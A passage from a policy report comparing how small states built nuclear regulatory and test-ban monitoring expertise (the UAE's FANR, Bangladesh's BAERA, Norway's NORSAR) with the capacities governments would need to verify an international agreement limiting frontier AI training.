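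FANR had about 110 employees, a set of regulations and a licensing process by the time it received its first construction application in 2010. The IAEA attributes this speed to clear government policy, detailed planning and the recruitment of experienced foreigners. Its account relies on information from the countries' own experts, which the agency did not assess against its safety standards, but there is little reason to doubt the dates and the headcount.

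FANR is also fairly independent of the companies it regulates. It reports to the minister of presidential affairs, and its own board adopts its budget. Since 2014, the law has required companies with a nuclear facility licence to pay 90% of that budget, so FANR does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for money to hire engineers. Relying on fees could make a regulator too friendly with the companies that pay them, but making payment compulsory should reduce that risk.

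Al Saadi and Winter (2019), who work at FANR, explain that Emirati law requires two licences for a nuclear plant, one to build it and one to load fuel and run the reactor. FANR took about two years to issue the first construction licence, which covered two of the four South Korean reactors at Barakah, and much longer to issue the operating licence.

ENEC, the state company that owns the Barakah plant, applied for an operating licence in 2015, and FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator, granted it for Unit 1 in February 2020. FANR reviewed a 14,000-page application, carried out more than 185 inspections and asked for about 2,000 further pieces of information, according to World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*. ENEC counts more than 310 FANR inspections in total, some of them in South Korea and the United States.

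Unit 1 also waited almost two years for FANR's approval after builders completed it in March 2018, the date given in World Nuclear News' *UAE regulator in final leg of Barakah operating licence assessment*. Paperwork was only part of the reason. The reactor could not run safely without certified operators, and FANR certified the plant's first ones only after construction had ended, according to World Nuclear News' *First Barakah operators receive regulatory certification*.

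Later units were easier to review. For Unit 2, which was part of the same application, FANR needed only about 59 further items of information (World Nuclear News, *UAE regulator issues second Barakah operating licence*). By Unit 4, Emirati experts made up 90% of the review team, which FANR presented as proof that its training strategy had worked (World Nuclear News, *Fourth Barakah unit receives operating licence*). That share is impressive, but it covers one team rather than the whole authority, and the fourth copy of a reactor is the least demanding to review. Reviewing a design new to FANR would be a better test of the team.

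### Using another country's review

FANR could draw on an earlier assessment of the reactor design. All five countries in the IAEA's case studies (the Emirates, Bangladesh, Turkey, Belarus and Pakistan) bought a type of reactor that the vendor's country had already licensed. The buyer's regulator gets the safety documents for the earlier plant, called the reference plant, and can learn from the regulator that reviewed them, so it can concentrate on what is different about the new plant.

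Barakah's reference plant was Shin Kori 3 and 4 in South Korea. FANR could learn a lot from the South Korean review about, for example, how the reactor should behave if a pipe broke, because the physics is the same in both countries. FANR still examined the reactor design for each licence, along with subjects where a foreign review would be much less useful.

FANR, the UAE's nuclear regulator, studied the geography and population around the plant, according to *UAE nuclear plant's Unit 4 receives operating licence*. An emergency plan depends on how many people live nearby and which roads they could leave by, so a plan written for a South Korean site would have been of little use.

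Climate matters because a reactor releases much of its heat into seawater, and warm water removes less heat than cold water. The Gulf is much warmer than the sea off South Korea, so a calculation based on South Korean sea temperatures could overestimate how well the cooling systems would work at Barakah. NucNet's *Plant Operation* lists cooling systems among the areas FANR assessed for Unit 3, along with security, emergency preparedness and radioactive waste.

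Barakah's operator, Nawah, was also new and had never run a reactor. South Korea's experience with its own operators could not show whether Nawah had enough trained people, so FANR assessed this separately. FANR also planned to have resident inspectors at the plant around the clock during the start-up of Unit 3, according to World Nuclear News' *Third Barakah unit receives operating licence*.

The reference plant, Shin Kori 3 and 4, was also not yet operating when FANR licensed construction at Barakah in 2012. FANR could use South Korea's review of the design, but there was no experience of running it. Shin Kori 3 and 4 began operating in January 2016, and had been running for about four years when FANR had to decide on fuel loading.

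### Bangladesh and Turkey

Russia's state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, offers newcomer countries a package in which it designs and builds the plant, trains the staff, supplies the fuel and supports operation, according to OSW's *An uncertain future for Rosatom’s nuclear technology exports* (2026). In Bangladesh, the Russian side has also helped the regulator.

| | United Arab Emirates | Bangladesh | Turkey |
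|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | South Korean consortium | Rosatom | Rosatom |
| Current regulator created | 2009 | 2012 | 2018 |
| First construction licence | 2012 | 2017 | 2018 |
| Reference plant in operation since | January 2016 | August 2016 | August 2016 |
| Owner of the operating company | Emirati state | Bangladeshi state | Russian parent |
| First electricity | August 2020 | November 2026 | Planned for 2026 |

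In 2019, two years after it licensed construction of the first of two reactors at Rooppur, the Bangladesh Atomic Energy Regulatory Authority (BAERA) still had only 30 technical staff and 55 support staff, 20 of them outsourced. FANR had 110 employees before it licensed anything, though that figure covers all staff and so is not directly comparable with BAERA's 30. BAERA was also responsible for a research reactor, radioactive waste and the use of radiation in hospitals.

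BAERA and the organisation responsible for nuclear power both report to the science ministry. The IAEA says this gives an appearance of potential conflicts, though BAERA replies that the law lets it make its own decisions. BAERA's internal management system, which sets out how staff should carry out tasks such as licensing, was still in draft after BAERA had issued the construction licences. An expert body attached to the Russian regulator was helping to write it.

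In December 2022, 15 senior regulators from ten countries and six IAEA staff spent 13 days reviewing Bangladesh's regulatory system. They praised the regulator, BAERA, for consulting expert committees about the plant. They also recommended that Bangladesh adopt a national safety policy, start updating its radiation rules and plan how BAERA would get enough trained and qualified staff, the IAEA reported. The first reactor had by then been under construction for five years.

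Another mission visited in August 2025 to look at the operator's readiness. It found the operator committed to safety but encouraged it to improve fire prevention and the supervision of plant operations, according to the IAEA (2025).

BAERA held up the project at least twice in 2026. After hearing from Rosatom, the government had planned to start loading fuel on 7 April, but BAERA was still reviewing documents, Nuclear Engineering International reported. BAERA issued the licence on 16 April, relying on reviews by national and international regulatory agencies, according to BSS's *Rooppur Nuclear Power Plant first unit gets commissioning license* (2026). Inspectors returned in July for what Daily Observer's *BAERA begins final inspection on RNPP Report* (2026) described as the final inspection before the first chain reaction.

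A fault in the automatic pressure-relief valves then delayed approval until 8 October. *Rooppur’s first reactor gets criticality approval, raising hopes of December grid power* (2026) reports that Russian specialists fixed the problem and the system passed its safety tests. The reactor started three days after the approval and first supplied electricity on 17 November, running at 350 of its 1,200 megawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (2026). It still needs BAERA's approval for the next phase of a trial period that should last about ten months.

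These delays are some evidence that BAERA did not simply approve whatever the vendor wanted, since a regulator that did would probably have cleared the April date. It is much less clear how good BAERA's own judgement is. Its staff may have found the valve fault themselves or heard about it from the Russians, who also repaired it. Md Shafiqul Islam, a professor of nuclear engineering in Dhaka, thinks BAERA still lacks the capacity to license small modular reactors, a newer type that Bangladesh is considering (bne IntelliNews' *Bangladesh should strengthen nuclear expertise before investing in SMRs*).

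Turkey depends on Russia even more. A Russian-owned company owns the Akkuyu plant and will operate it, and OSW lists the project's $20–22 billion cost as entirely Russian-funded. Turkey's present regulator dates from July 2018, three months after an older authority licensed construction of the first reactor, so it had to take over staff and unfinished work from that authority. The Turkish regulator checks some things in Russia. In July 2025 a Turkish delegation watched practical exams on a plant simulator in Novovoronezh, home of Akkuyu's reference plant, according to Rostechnadzor (2025), the Russian regulator.

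### Buying expert advice

Hardly any regulator employs specialists in every subject it has to assess, from earthquakes to steam pipes. Many rely on a technical support organisation, an expert body that analyses safety questions but leaves decisions to the regulator. It may also repeat the operator's calculations with its own software, carry out experiments or train the regulator's staff. Pakistan's regulator, which had about 850 employees in 2017, has two such centres. Bangladesh's regulator, BAERA, is much smaller and got help from the Russian regulator's technical support organisation.

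The IAEA sets conditions for a regulator's use of outside experts. The experts' advice to the regulator must be independent of any support they give the operator. The regulator must have enough knowledgeable staff to supervise and evaluate their work. It should also keep a questioning attitude and avoid relying too heavily on them, especially when experts disagree about very unlikely but disastrous events. In those cases it should err on the side of caution.

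Suppose an adviser tells BAERA that a flood high enough to disable the pumps at Rooppur, which stands on the Ganges, will happen only once in 10,000 years. An official can question this estimate without being able to produce it, but has to know to ask how long the river records are. If they cover only 100 years, the adviser must have extrapolated far beyond them, and a slightly different statistical method might give once in 1,000 years. The chance of such a flood over a 60-year operating life would then be about 6% instead of 0.6%.

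The IAEA accepts that a young regulator may need substantial outside support at first, but expects it to plan for more staff of its own so that it depends less on outsiders in the long term. People who can ask these questions are expensive, and a regulator with a good adviser may be tempted to do without them.

### Whether the vendor's country can be an honest adviser

Advice from the vendor's country comes with a conflict of interest. The Russian state owns Rosatom, which wants Rooppur to start on time and to impress other customers. The same state runs the regulator whose experts have helped BAERA. Those experts are formally separate from Rosatom and may be honest. But an expert who found a serious flaw in the design would embarrass the Russian government and have to explain why Russia had approved the same kind of reactor at home.

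Under IAEA guidance, a country can use outside expertise but remains responsible for nuclear safety. The agency's guide to the Milestones approach treats safety as each country's responsibility to its own citizens and to the rest of the world. SSG-16 adds that outside support does not relieve a regulator of its duties. The IAEA still recommends working with the vendor's regulator, because that regulator has already assessed the technology and knows the quality of the main manufacturers.

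This establishes who is accountable, but it doesn't show that the regulator has made an independent judgement. If BAERA's staff receive a Russian assessment and are unable to spot any faults in it, their signature adds very little safety, even though it is the one that counts in law. The IAEA is also not neutral. Its statute requires it to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, so it has a reason to reassure countries that want a reactor.

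Advice from several countries would be better protection. The 2022 review team in Bangladesh included regulators from Britain, India, Japan, the United States and other countries, but none from Russia. The Emirates went further and hired foreign experts as FANR employees. These experts could criticise a South Korean design without embarrassing their employer, and they stayed long enough to train their replacements. Poorer countries would find this hard to copy because they would have to pay international salaries for years.

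### How far the comparison with AI goes

FANR could get answers to 2,000 questions because the plant could not start without its licence, whereas a developer of AI models can usually sell to a small country without permission. FANR also had years to recruit before it had a reactor to regulate, but people start using a new chatbot on the day of its release, whether or not their government has staff who understand it.

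A review as slow as Barakah's would also be useless for AI. Nearly five years of review makes sense for a reactor that may run for 60, but an AI model may have a successor within three months. The nearest equivalent to the South Korean regulator is probably the American testing center, and much of its work is secret, so a foreign government cannot get the documents that FANR could.

A small country could copy the way FANR divided the work. A closed model's ability to hack is much the same wherever its customers live, so a government could rely on a British report for that part of the assessment. Safeguards can be weaker in some languages, and a local bank or hospital may connect the model to systems that no foreign tester has seen. The East African telecoms regulator could assign its few experts to those differences, as long as it knew exactly which model and which safeguards the British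 had tested.

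## Nuclear test bans: how states without the bomb learned to check compliance

Checking a ban on nuclear tests is harder than regulating a nuclear plant. A regulator examines a plant in its own country and can withhold a licence until the operator answers its questions, whereas a government checking a test ban must judge what another government has done underground, in secret, perhaps thousands of kilometres away. Several states without nuclear weapons learned to do this during the Cold War, and two of them, Sweden and Norway, helped design the worldwide monitoring system that governments use today.

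The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests because nobody could yet verify a ban on them reliably. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so seismologists had to tell the two apart. They then had to estimate the explosion's yield, the energy it released, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of chemical explosive).

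### Sweden and Norway build expertise

Sweden had weapons scientists to draw on, while most small countries had no comparable group. *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War* (Jonter and Rosengren, 2013) describes how the country's defence research agency studied after the Second World War whether Sweden could acquire nuclear weapons. The government kept that option open until 1968, when it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons.

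Sweden joined the disarmament talks in Geneva in 1962. In September 1965, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, it submitted a memorandum on international cooperation in detecting underground explosions. The following spring it invited scientists from countries such as Japan, India, Australia and Canada to form a "detection club" that would exchange seismic data. *Swedish Disarmament Bid*, a newspaper report of the time, explains the deadlock Sweden hoped to break. The United States insisted on on-site inspections of suspicious events, and the Soviet Union refused to allow foreign inspectors on its soil. This disagreement would matter less as seismologists became better at identifying explosions from abroad.

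To get its own data, Sweden opened a seismic station near Hagfors in 1969, on solid granite far from industrial noise. According to Olsson, Grumer and Ivandic, in *Upgrade of the Swedish auxiliary seismic array AS101 in Hagfors*, the station was meant to record nuclear tests for research and to share the data with other countries.

Norway's geology was good for recording Soviet tests, and under a 1968 agreement the United States paid to build and run a seismic array there, with 22 groups of sensors spread over 110 kilometres. A Norwegian institute, NORSAR, ran the array, and the agreement allowed the data to be shared openly. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all worked at NORSAR, recount this history in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. In 1976 the US agency that funded the array changed its priorities and cut the 22 groups to seven, which showed the drawback of relying on American money.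 But the Norwegian staff stayed and used some of the spare sensors to develop a much smaller and cheaper type of array that other countries later copied.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

On 22 April 1976, Sweden formally proposed that the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva set up a group of government scientists to design a global monitoring system. Under the proposed terms, recorded in the conference's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1976), the group would specify the stations, the data they should send, the communication links and the work of the data centres. It would also estimate what such a system could detect, but would leave governments to decide whether this was good enough to verify a test ban. A state could take part without accepting that the system was adequate.

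This division of labour probably made the group possible. At the same meeting, the British delegate argued that states could not adequately verify a complete test ban with their own seismic instruments. He said weak signals fell into an "area of darkness" where nobody could tell an explosion from an earthquake, and he believed that in some circumstances a 50-kiloton test could fall within it. He still welcomed the Swedish proposal because he thought international cooperation had a good chance of making stronger signals easier to identify. The proposed terms allowed Britain to take part without withdrawing its objection.

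The committee created the Group of Scientific Experts that July, and the group lasted 20 years. Its chairmen, Ulf Ericsson and then Ola Dahlman, were both Swedish. Its scientific secretary was Frode Ringdal of NORSAR, although Norway was only an observer in the committee.

The group tested its ideas in three international trials. In 1984, 75 stations in 37 countries sent basic readings, such as the time and strength of a signal, to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia. In 1991, participants also exchanged the recordings themselves, and a fourth centre joined in Canberra. The experts concluded from this trial that a permanent system should have only one centre. The last trial began in 1995 with a single centre in Arlington. The United States paid for the centre, which had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. By the time it closed in March 2000,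 60 countries were taking part.

Norway could not afford to host a centre for the first two trials, as Sweden did, so NORSAR sent analysts to work at the centres in Stockholm and Arlington. One of them later became a lead analyst for the permanent system. Taking part was cheap for Norway, whose foreign ministry paid NORSAR about 0.8 million kroner a year (a little over $100,000) in the mid-1990s for its work with the group. That figure excludes the arrays, which the Americans still largely funded.

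### What a magnitude of 6.1 means

Even with good data, a government could reach a badly wrong conclusion. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. For many years, Americans argued over whether the Soviet Union was breaking it.

They could not measure the yield of a Soviet test directly, so they inferred it from the seismic magnitude, using the formula

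m = a + b log Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and log is the logarithm to base 10. Seismologists work out a and b from past explosions whose yields they know. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published values for both countries' main test sites. For Nevada, a is 3.92 and b is 0.81, from work by Murphy in 1981. For Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, a is 4.45 and b is 0.75, from a 1992 study by Ringdal and others. Both formulas assume an explosion in hard rock.

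Suppose a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.1. With the Nevada values, log Y = (6.1 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.69, so the yield is about 490 kilotons, more than three times the limit. With the Semipalatinsk values, log Y = (6.1 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75 = 2.20, so the yield is about 160 kilotons.

| Magnitude | Yield with the Nevada formula | Yield with the Semipalatinsk formula |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 370 kilotons | 117 kilotons |
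| 6.1 | 490 kilotons | 160 kilotons |
| 6.2 | 650 kilotons | 215 kilotons |

The difference comes from the rock. Nevada is geologically young, and the movement of the Pacific and North American plates is still deforming it, so the rock beneath the test site absorbs much of an explosion's energy. Semipalatinsk stands on old, stable rock that transmits the energy efficiently, so an explosion there looks bigger on distant seismometers than an equal one in Nevada.

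The table also shows that even the right formula leaves much uncertainty near the limit. An error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the Semipalatinsk estimate from 160 kilotons to 117 or 215, so a reading of 6.1 would not have proved a violation. An official who knew only the magnitude and the Nevada formula would have had no reason to doubt that the Soviets were cheating. A system card that reports 99 refusals in 100 can mislead officials in the same way.

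### How the dispute ended

Seismologists understood the general difference between the sites well before the dispute ended. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explained it in *Physics Today* and noted that the United States had published enough of its own yields to calibrate the Nevada formula. Seismologists lacked calibration data for the Soviet site, and explosions in its southern part still looked suspiciously large.

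The usual magnitude relies on P waves, which arrive first and travel down through the deep rock under the test site. In 1986 the American seismologist Otto Nuttli suggested using Lg waves instead, which travel through the Earth's crust and might give a more reliable estimate. NORSAR's scientists compared the two kinds of wave in digital recordings of Soviet tests made 4,000 kilometres away. They found that explosions in the south of the site produced P waves that were unusually strong relative to their Lg waves. The suspicious readings could come from local geology rather than larger bombs.

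In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to measure each other's nuclear explosions at close range. Each set off a test at its own site while the other side's instruments recorded it. NORSAR's Lg measurement of the Soviet explosion was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. But a single station could be badly wrong. One of NORSAR's small arrays measured a magnitude of 5.1 for the American test and 6.9 for the Soviet one, although their yields were similar, because the rock at the array's location focused waves from Kazakhstan. Applying the Nevada formula to the 6.9 reading would have given a yield of nearly five megatons.

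Ringdal and colleagues report that the two governments' disagreement over yields then disappeared. They are describing their own institute's success, but Soviet scientists published the yields of some older tests, which allowed an independent check. NORSAR (1989) found that Lg estimates for four of these tests, a small sample, fitted the published yields much better than ordinary magnitudes did. The comparison also confirmed a shift of about 0.13 in magnitude between two parts of the same test area, enough to change an estimated yield by around half.

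NORSAR's experts could explain why the accusation might be wrong, but Norway could not have ended the dispute by itself. Ending it required Soviet consent to measurements at the site and the release of Soviet figures.

### The test-ban treaty and its data

The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. It bans nuclear explosions of any size. It has not entered into force because all 44 countries listed in the treaty must ratify it first, and some have refused. The treaty's preparatory commission, the CTBTO, has nevertheless built most of the monitoring system.

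| Type of station | Planned number | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 (50 primary, 120 auxiliary) | Vibrations in the ground |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the atmosphere |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound waves in the ocean |
| Radionuclide | 80, supported by 16 laboratories | Radioactive particles and, at 40 of them, gases |

The seismic stations can detect an underground explosion, but a large chemical blast can produce similar waves. Radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground can show that the explosion was nuclear. By mid-2025, the commission had certified 26 of the 40 planned detectors for this gas (CTBTO, 2025).

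The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Its analysts work out where and when each event happened and publish bulletins, including lists that leave out events with clearly natural features. Member states can get both the bulletins and the raw data. The centre does not declare that a country has tested a bomb. Early in the treaty negotiations, governments insisted that states should make the final judgement. This differs from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff assess whether countries are complying.

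The rule protects governments from being accused by international officials, which was presumably part of its appeal. It also means each state needs someone who can interpret the data from Vienna. Most states use a national data centre, usually at a geological or defence research institute, which receives the data and advises the government. Ringdal and colleagues warn that the task could be particularly difficult for developing countries without the necessary experts.

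The treaty allows inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event as a last resort, but only after the treaty enters into force. Until then, the commission holds practice exercises, including one planned for Namibia in 2026 with around 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. States nominated the people who would play the inspectors.

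### Judging real events

An early case shows that detecting an explosion is not enough to identify it. In September 1979, Soviet scientists set off a nuclear device of a third of a kiloton beside a Ukrainian coal mine to see whether it would clear out methane. NORSAR's computer detected the signal from 2,200 kilometres away, but the analyst thought the recording too poor to include in the monthly bulletin. The explosion was also missing from the other lists that NORSAR later checked. NORSAR did not learn what it had recorded until 1992, after the newspaper *Izvestiya* revealed the explosion.

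By 1997 NORSAR was better placed to help. On 16 August the monitoring network picked up a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, a former Soviet test site in the Arctic. The US government sent Russia an official query, and the *Washington Times* reported that American officials suspected a nuclear test. NORSAR told the Americans that the event was about 100 kilometres east of the island, under the Kara Sea, and that a weaker tremor had followed there, as often happens after an earthquake. In November an independent American panel concluded that the event was almost certainly not nuclear, though the panel could not say for certain whether it was an earthquake or an explosion.

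The nuclear tests by India and Pakistan in May 1998 raised a different question, because both governments announced them and had reason to exaggerate.

| Test | Announced yield | NORSAR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| India, 11 May | 55 kilotons in three explosions | 15–20 kilotons |
| India, 13 May | 0.5 and 0.3 kilotons | Unlikely to have happened as claimed |
| Pakistan, 28 May | Up to 40 kilotons in five explosions | 5–10 kilotons |
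| Pakistan, 30 May | 12 kilotons | 3–5 kilotons |

NORSAR could compare the Indian test of 11 May with its recordings of India's first nuclear explosion, which took place at the same site in 1974 and had a yield of 10 to 15 kilotons. The two sets of waves had almost the same shape, and the new ones were only slightly larger. Both formulas put the yield far below the Indian figure of 55 kilotons. For NORSAR's magnitude of 5.1, the Semipalatinsk values give about 7 kilotons and the Nevada values about 29.

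None of the treaty's stations detected the two explosions that India announced for 13 May. NORSAR used data from a station in Pakistan, outside the treaty network but close to the test site, to help calculate the largest event that could have gone undetected, which was magnitude 2.5. Even the Nevada formula, applied well below the yields it was made for, converts that magnitude to less than 20 tons of explosive, while India announced 300 tons for the smaller explosion. This is strong evidence against India's announcement but not proof, because loose ground can muffle an explosion.

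The monitoring system detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. Analysts in Vienna located them, and the commission briefed its members in special sessions. Governments could also check with their own instruments. Lund's *Developments in rapid large scale monitoring of underwater activities* shows recordings of all six from a single station at Linköping in Sweden, about 7,400 kilometres away. NORSAR gave the Norwegian authorities more detailed assessments than the Vienna centre's mandate allows. These tests were a fairly easy case, because North Korea announced them. A small, unannounced test near a busy mine would demand much more of a national data centre.

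### Who can use the data

All 187 countries that have signed the treaty are entitled to the data, but some have lacked the means to use them. In 2022 the commission launched National Data Centres for All, which aims to enable every signatory to obtain and analyse the data. According to the CTBTO, the programme offers training, helps countries to designate a data centre and open secure accounts, and supplies equipment to the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. Much of the training is in the participants' own languages (CTBTO, 2026).

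A government with an account and a computer still needs trained seismologists, and nuclear tests are too rare to give them regular practice. The commission's data have other uses, which partly solves this problem. National tsunami warning centres can receive the data almost immediately, and researchers use them to study whales and monsoon rains, according to a CTBTO fact sheet (2026). A government therefore has reasons to pay for analysts even when nobody is testing bombs, and the analysts can practise on earthquakes every day.

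The teams can be small. In 2020, one person did all the waveform analysis at Sweden's national data centre. By August 2025 there were five, according to Olsson and colleagues, not counting people who work on radioactive samples. NORSAR keeps staff on duty around the clock so that it can advise the foreign ministry quickly. But neither Sweden nor Norway has to run the global network alone, and both teams inherited methods and contacts from half a century of work, so five newcomers with the same data would not have the same judgement.

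### Inspecting a warhead without learning its secrets

Seismic waves from a nuclear test cross borders, so other states can record them without permission. Checking that a country has dismantled a nuclear warhead is harder, because inspectors have to enter highly secret buildings. Inspections by a state without nuclear weapons also raise a legal problem. According to a British-Norwegian paper for the 2010 NPT Review Conference, the host must not disclose sensitive information about weapons, and the inspectors must take care not to acquire it.

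Britain and Norway tried to find a way around this together. The partners included four Norwegian research institutes and authorities, the British defence ministry and its Atomic Weapons Establishment (NORSAR, 2012). In their first exercise, the two countries swapped their real roles, with Norway playing a nuclear state dismantling a warhead and Britain playing a non-nuclear state inspecting the process. The main visit took place in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010). In 2010 they changed places, and Norwegians inspected in Britain.

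The host let the inspectors in under strict rules, an arrangement called managed access. The host could, for example, cover equipment or decide where the inspectors stood, as long as they could still follow the warhead from one stage to the next. The two countries also designed an "information barrier", a device that takes the secret readings from a radiation detector and releases only an unclassified result. An inspector might learn that a sealed container held the expected material without seeing the readings, which could reveal details of the warhead's design.

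Both sides have to trust such a device, a difficulty that would also arise in checking an AI agreement. A host that built it alone could make it pass every container, and inspectors who built it could hide a recorder inside. Britain and Norway therefore designed the device together and tested two prototypes during the 2009 visit.

The exercises showed that a country without nuclear weapons can do useful work inside a weapons plant without learning how to build a bomb. But the task was easier than it would be in practice, because Norway and Britain are allies and the imaginary host had declared its warhead and invited the inspectors in. An information barrier can help confirm that a declared object is what the host says it is, but it cannot reveal a warhead the host has not declared.

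## Checking compliance with an international AI agreement

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the training of frontier AI models, so nobody has had to inspect a data centre the way Norway and Britain practised inspecting a warhead. Governments have mostly held meetings and issued declarations. In July, all 193 UN member states met for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system to govern AI. That summer, the G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, and 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these, and none appears to include a way of checking what a developer trains.

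In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI development. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that such tools would let the two countries slow down together without naively trusting each other.

Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable at present. The United States can already regulate its own companies, so it has no incentive to bind them by treaty, and China cannot accept giving outsiders access to confidential model weights. Better verification technology would not change the American position, but it might weaken the Chinese objection, because much of the research is on ways to prove compliance without handing over the weights.

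### What inspectors would look at

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out ways to locate AI chips, rule out large training runs and confirm that testers are evaluating the right model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on work that uses thousands of leading chips for months. Inspectors would have to check that a country's declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, and that the country is not hiding other large-scale work in a known or secret data centre.

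Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own if fully developed, so a party trying to cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Researchers have often broken such features, and a fix could mean replacing millions of chips |
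| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Sensors | Meters record power use, while trusted computers repeat parts of the declared work | Large margins of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees can report violations to inspectors in private | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
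| Interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions in what employees tell them | Employees may lie well |
| National intelligence | States spy on one another | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying need little new technology, but the other layers of verification still have serious unsolved problems. Harack, Trager and colleagues judged in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after five years of serious effort. They were much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons. Scher and Thiergart add that a country could make up for much of the missing technology by letting inspectors into its data centres.

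### What a government would have to understand

A country with no frontier lab that joins an international AI agreement has to judge the findings inspectors send it. Chip inventories seem the easiest to judge. Companies register their chips, and inspectors visit, check a random sample and install cameras to make sure that none leave. To interpret the results, the government has to know how much a sample can prove. If 5% of the registered chips are missing and inspectors look for 50 at random, they have a 92% chance of finding at least one missing. If 1% are missing, the chance falls to about 40%. A clean result is therefore good evidence against large-scale smuggling but weak evidence against a small diversion. The government also has to know how often chips fail, because a missing chip may have been scrapped.

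Evidence of a hidden data centre would probably come first from satellite pictures, electricity records or purchases of specialised equipment. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite pictures can be used to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, so a picture of a large building with powerful cooling proves little. A government would also have to understand distributed training, in which several sites are used to train one model. Otherwise it might clear five modest data centres individually without checking whether they were training the same model.

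To let inspectors check a declared training run, the developer could keep its code, its data and copies of the model from different stages. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run on computers that both sides trust and compare the results. A small mismatch would not prove cheating, because computers round numbers as they add them, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A match is not conclusive either, because a developer might design its code or data to fool the inspectors. To dispute a finding, a government would need someone who knows how large an innocent mismatch can be and which tricks the inspectors ruled out.

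Inspectors can also check how a data centre is wired. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. Such a group could still answer users' questions in text, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, because chips that train a model together must exchange huge amounts of data. An inspector can confirm the wiring without seeing any code. Whether the wiring still prevents training depends on current training methods, so a government relying on an old assessment could be wrong if developers had since found ways to train with less communication.

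Using whistleblower reports requires knowing who does what in an AI company. An electrician may know about an undeclared hall full of chips but not what they are computing, while a researcher may know the model but not where it runs. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit a building that the inspectors control, so that a visit does not single anyone out. They would pay rewards only for allegations that someone can independently confirm. They also counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a company hiding a violation might have to keep many people quiet. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

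With model evaluations, a government would face the same elicitation problems as with a system card, and would also have to check whether the developer submitted the model it actually uses. Inspectors could compare cryptographic hashes of the two sets of weights. Identical hashes show that the files are the same, but not that the evaluation was done well. An official who confused the two might accept a careless evaluation because the hashes matched.

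### A verdict that depends on one estimate

A limit on training might seem simpler because it is a number. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes 10^26 operations as an emerging standard for deciding which models deserve extra scrutiny. Suppose a treaty bans any training run above that level, and inspectors confirm that a developer used 20,000 chips for 100 days. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. The size of the run is

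operations = chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. A chip often falls short of its peak because it is waiting for data.

| Utilisation | Operations in 100 days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.2 × 10^25 | About half the limit |
| 50% | 8.6 × 10^25 | Below the limit |
| 60% | 1.04 × 10^26 | Above the limit |

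The run breaks the treaty if utilisation was above about 58%, so parties who agree on the number of chips and days can still disagree about whether it did. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the programming, and that about 50% is common in training. The developer's claim of 30% would therefore be low and an inspector's estimate of 60% high, but both would be possible.

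Electricity meters would give only a rough estimate of how much computation was done, because the energy a chip uses per operation depends on the kind of calculation, how often it fetches data from memory, and its temperature. The training speed of Meta's Llama 3 models varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. An expert could narrow the estimate by comparing the run with similar ones, modelling the chip or repeating part of the work, but a layperson would have to decide whose estimate to trust.

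The utilisation rate that inspectors assume can also make an honest developer look guilty. The 20,000 chips provided 48 million chip-hours. Suppose the developer declares 5.2 × 10^25 operations, and the inspectors assume 60% utilisation. The declared run would then have needed only 24 million chip-hours, leaving half the available time unexplained. The developer may have used its chips inefficiently, or it may have run a secret project of the same size. If the inspectors assumed 30% instead, the declared run would account for all 48 million chip-hours, and they would miss any secret project.

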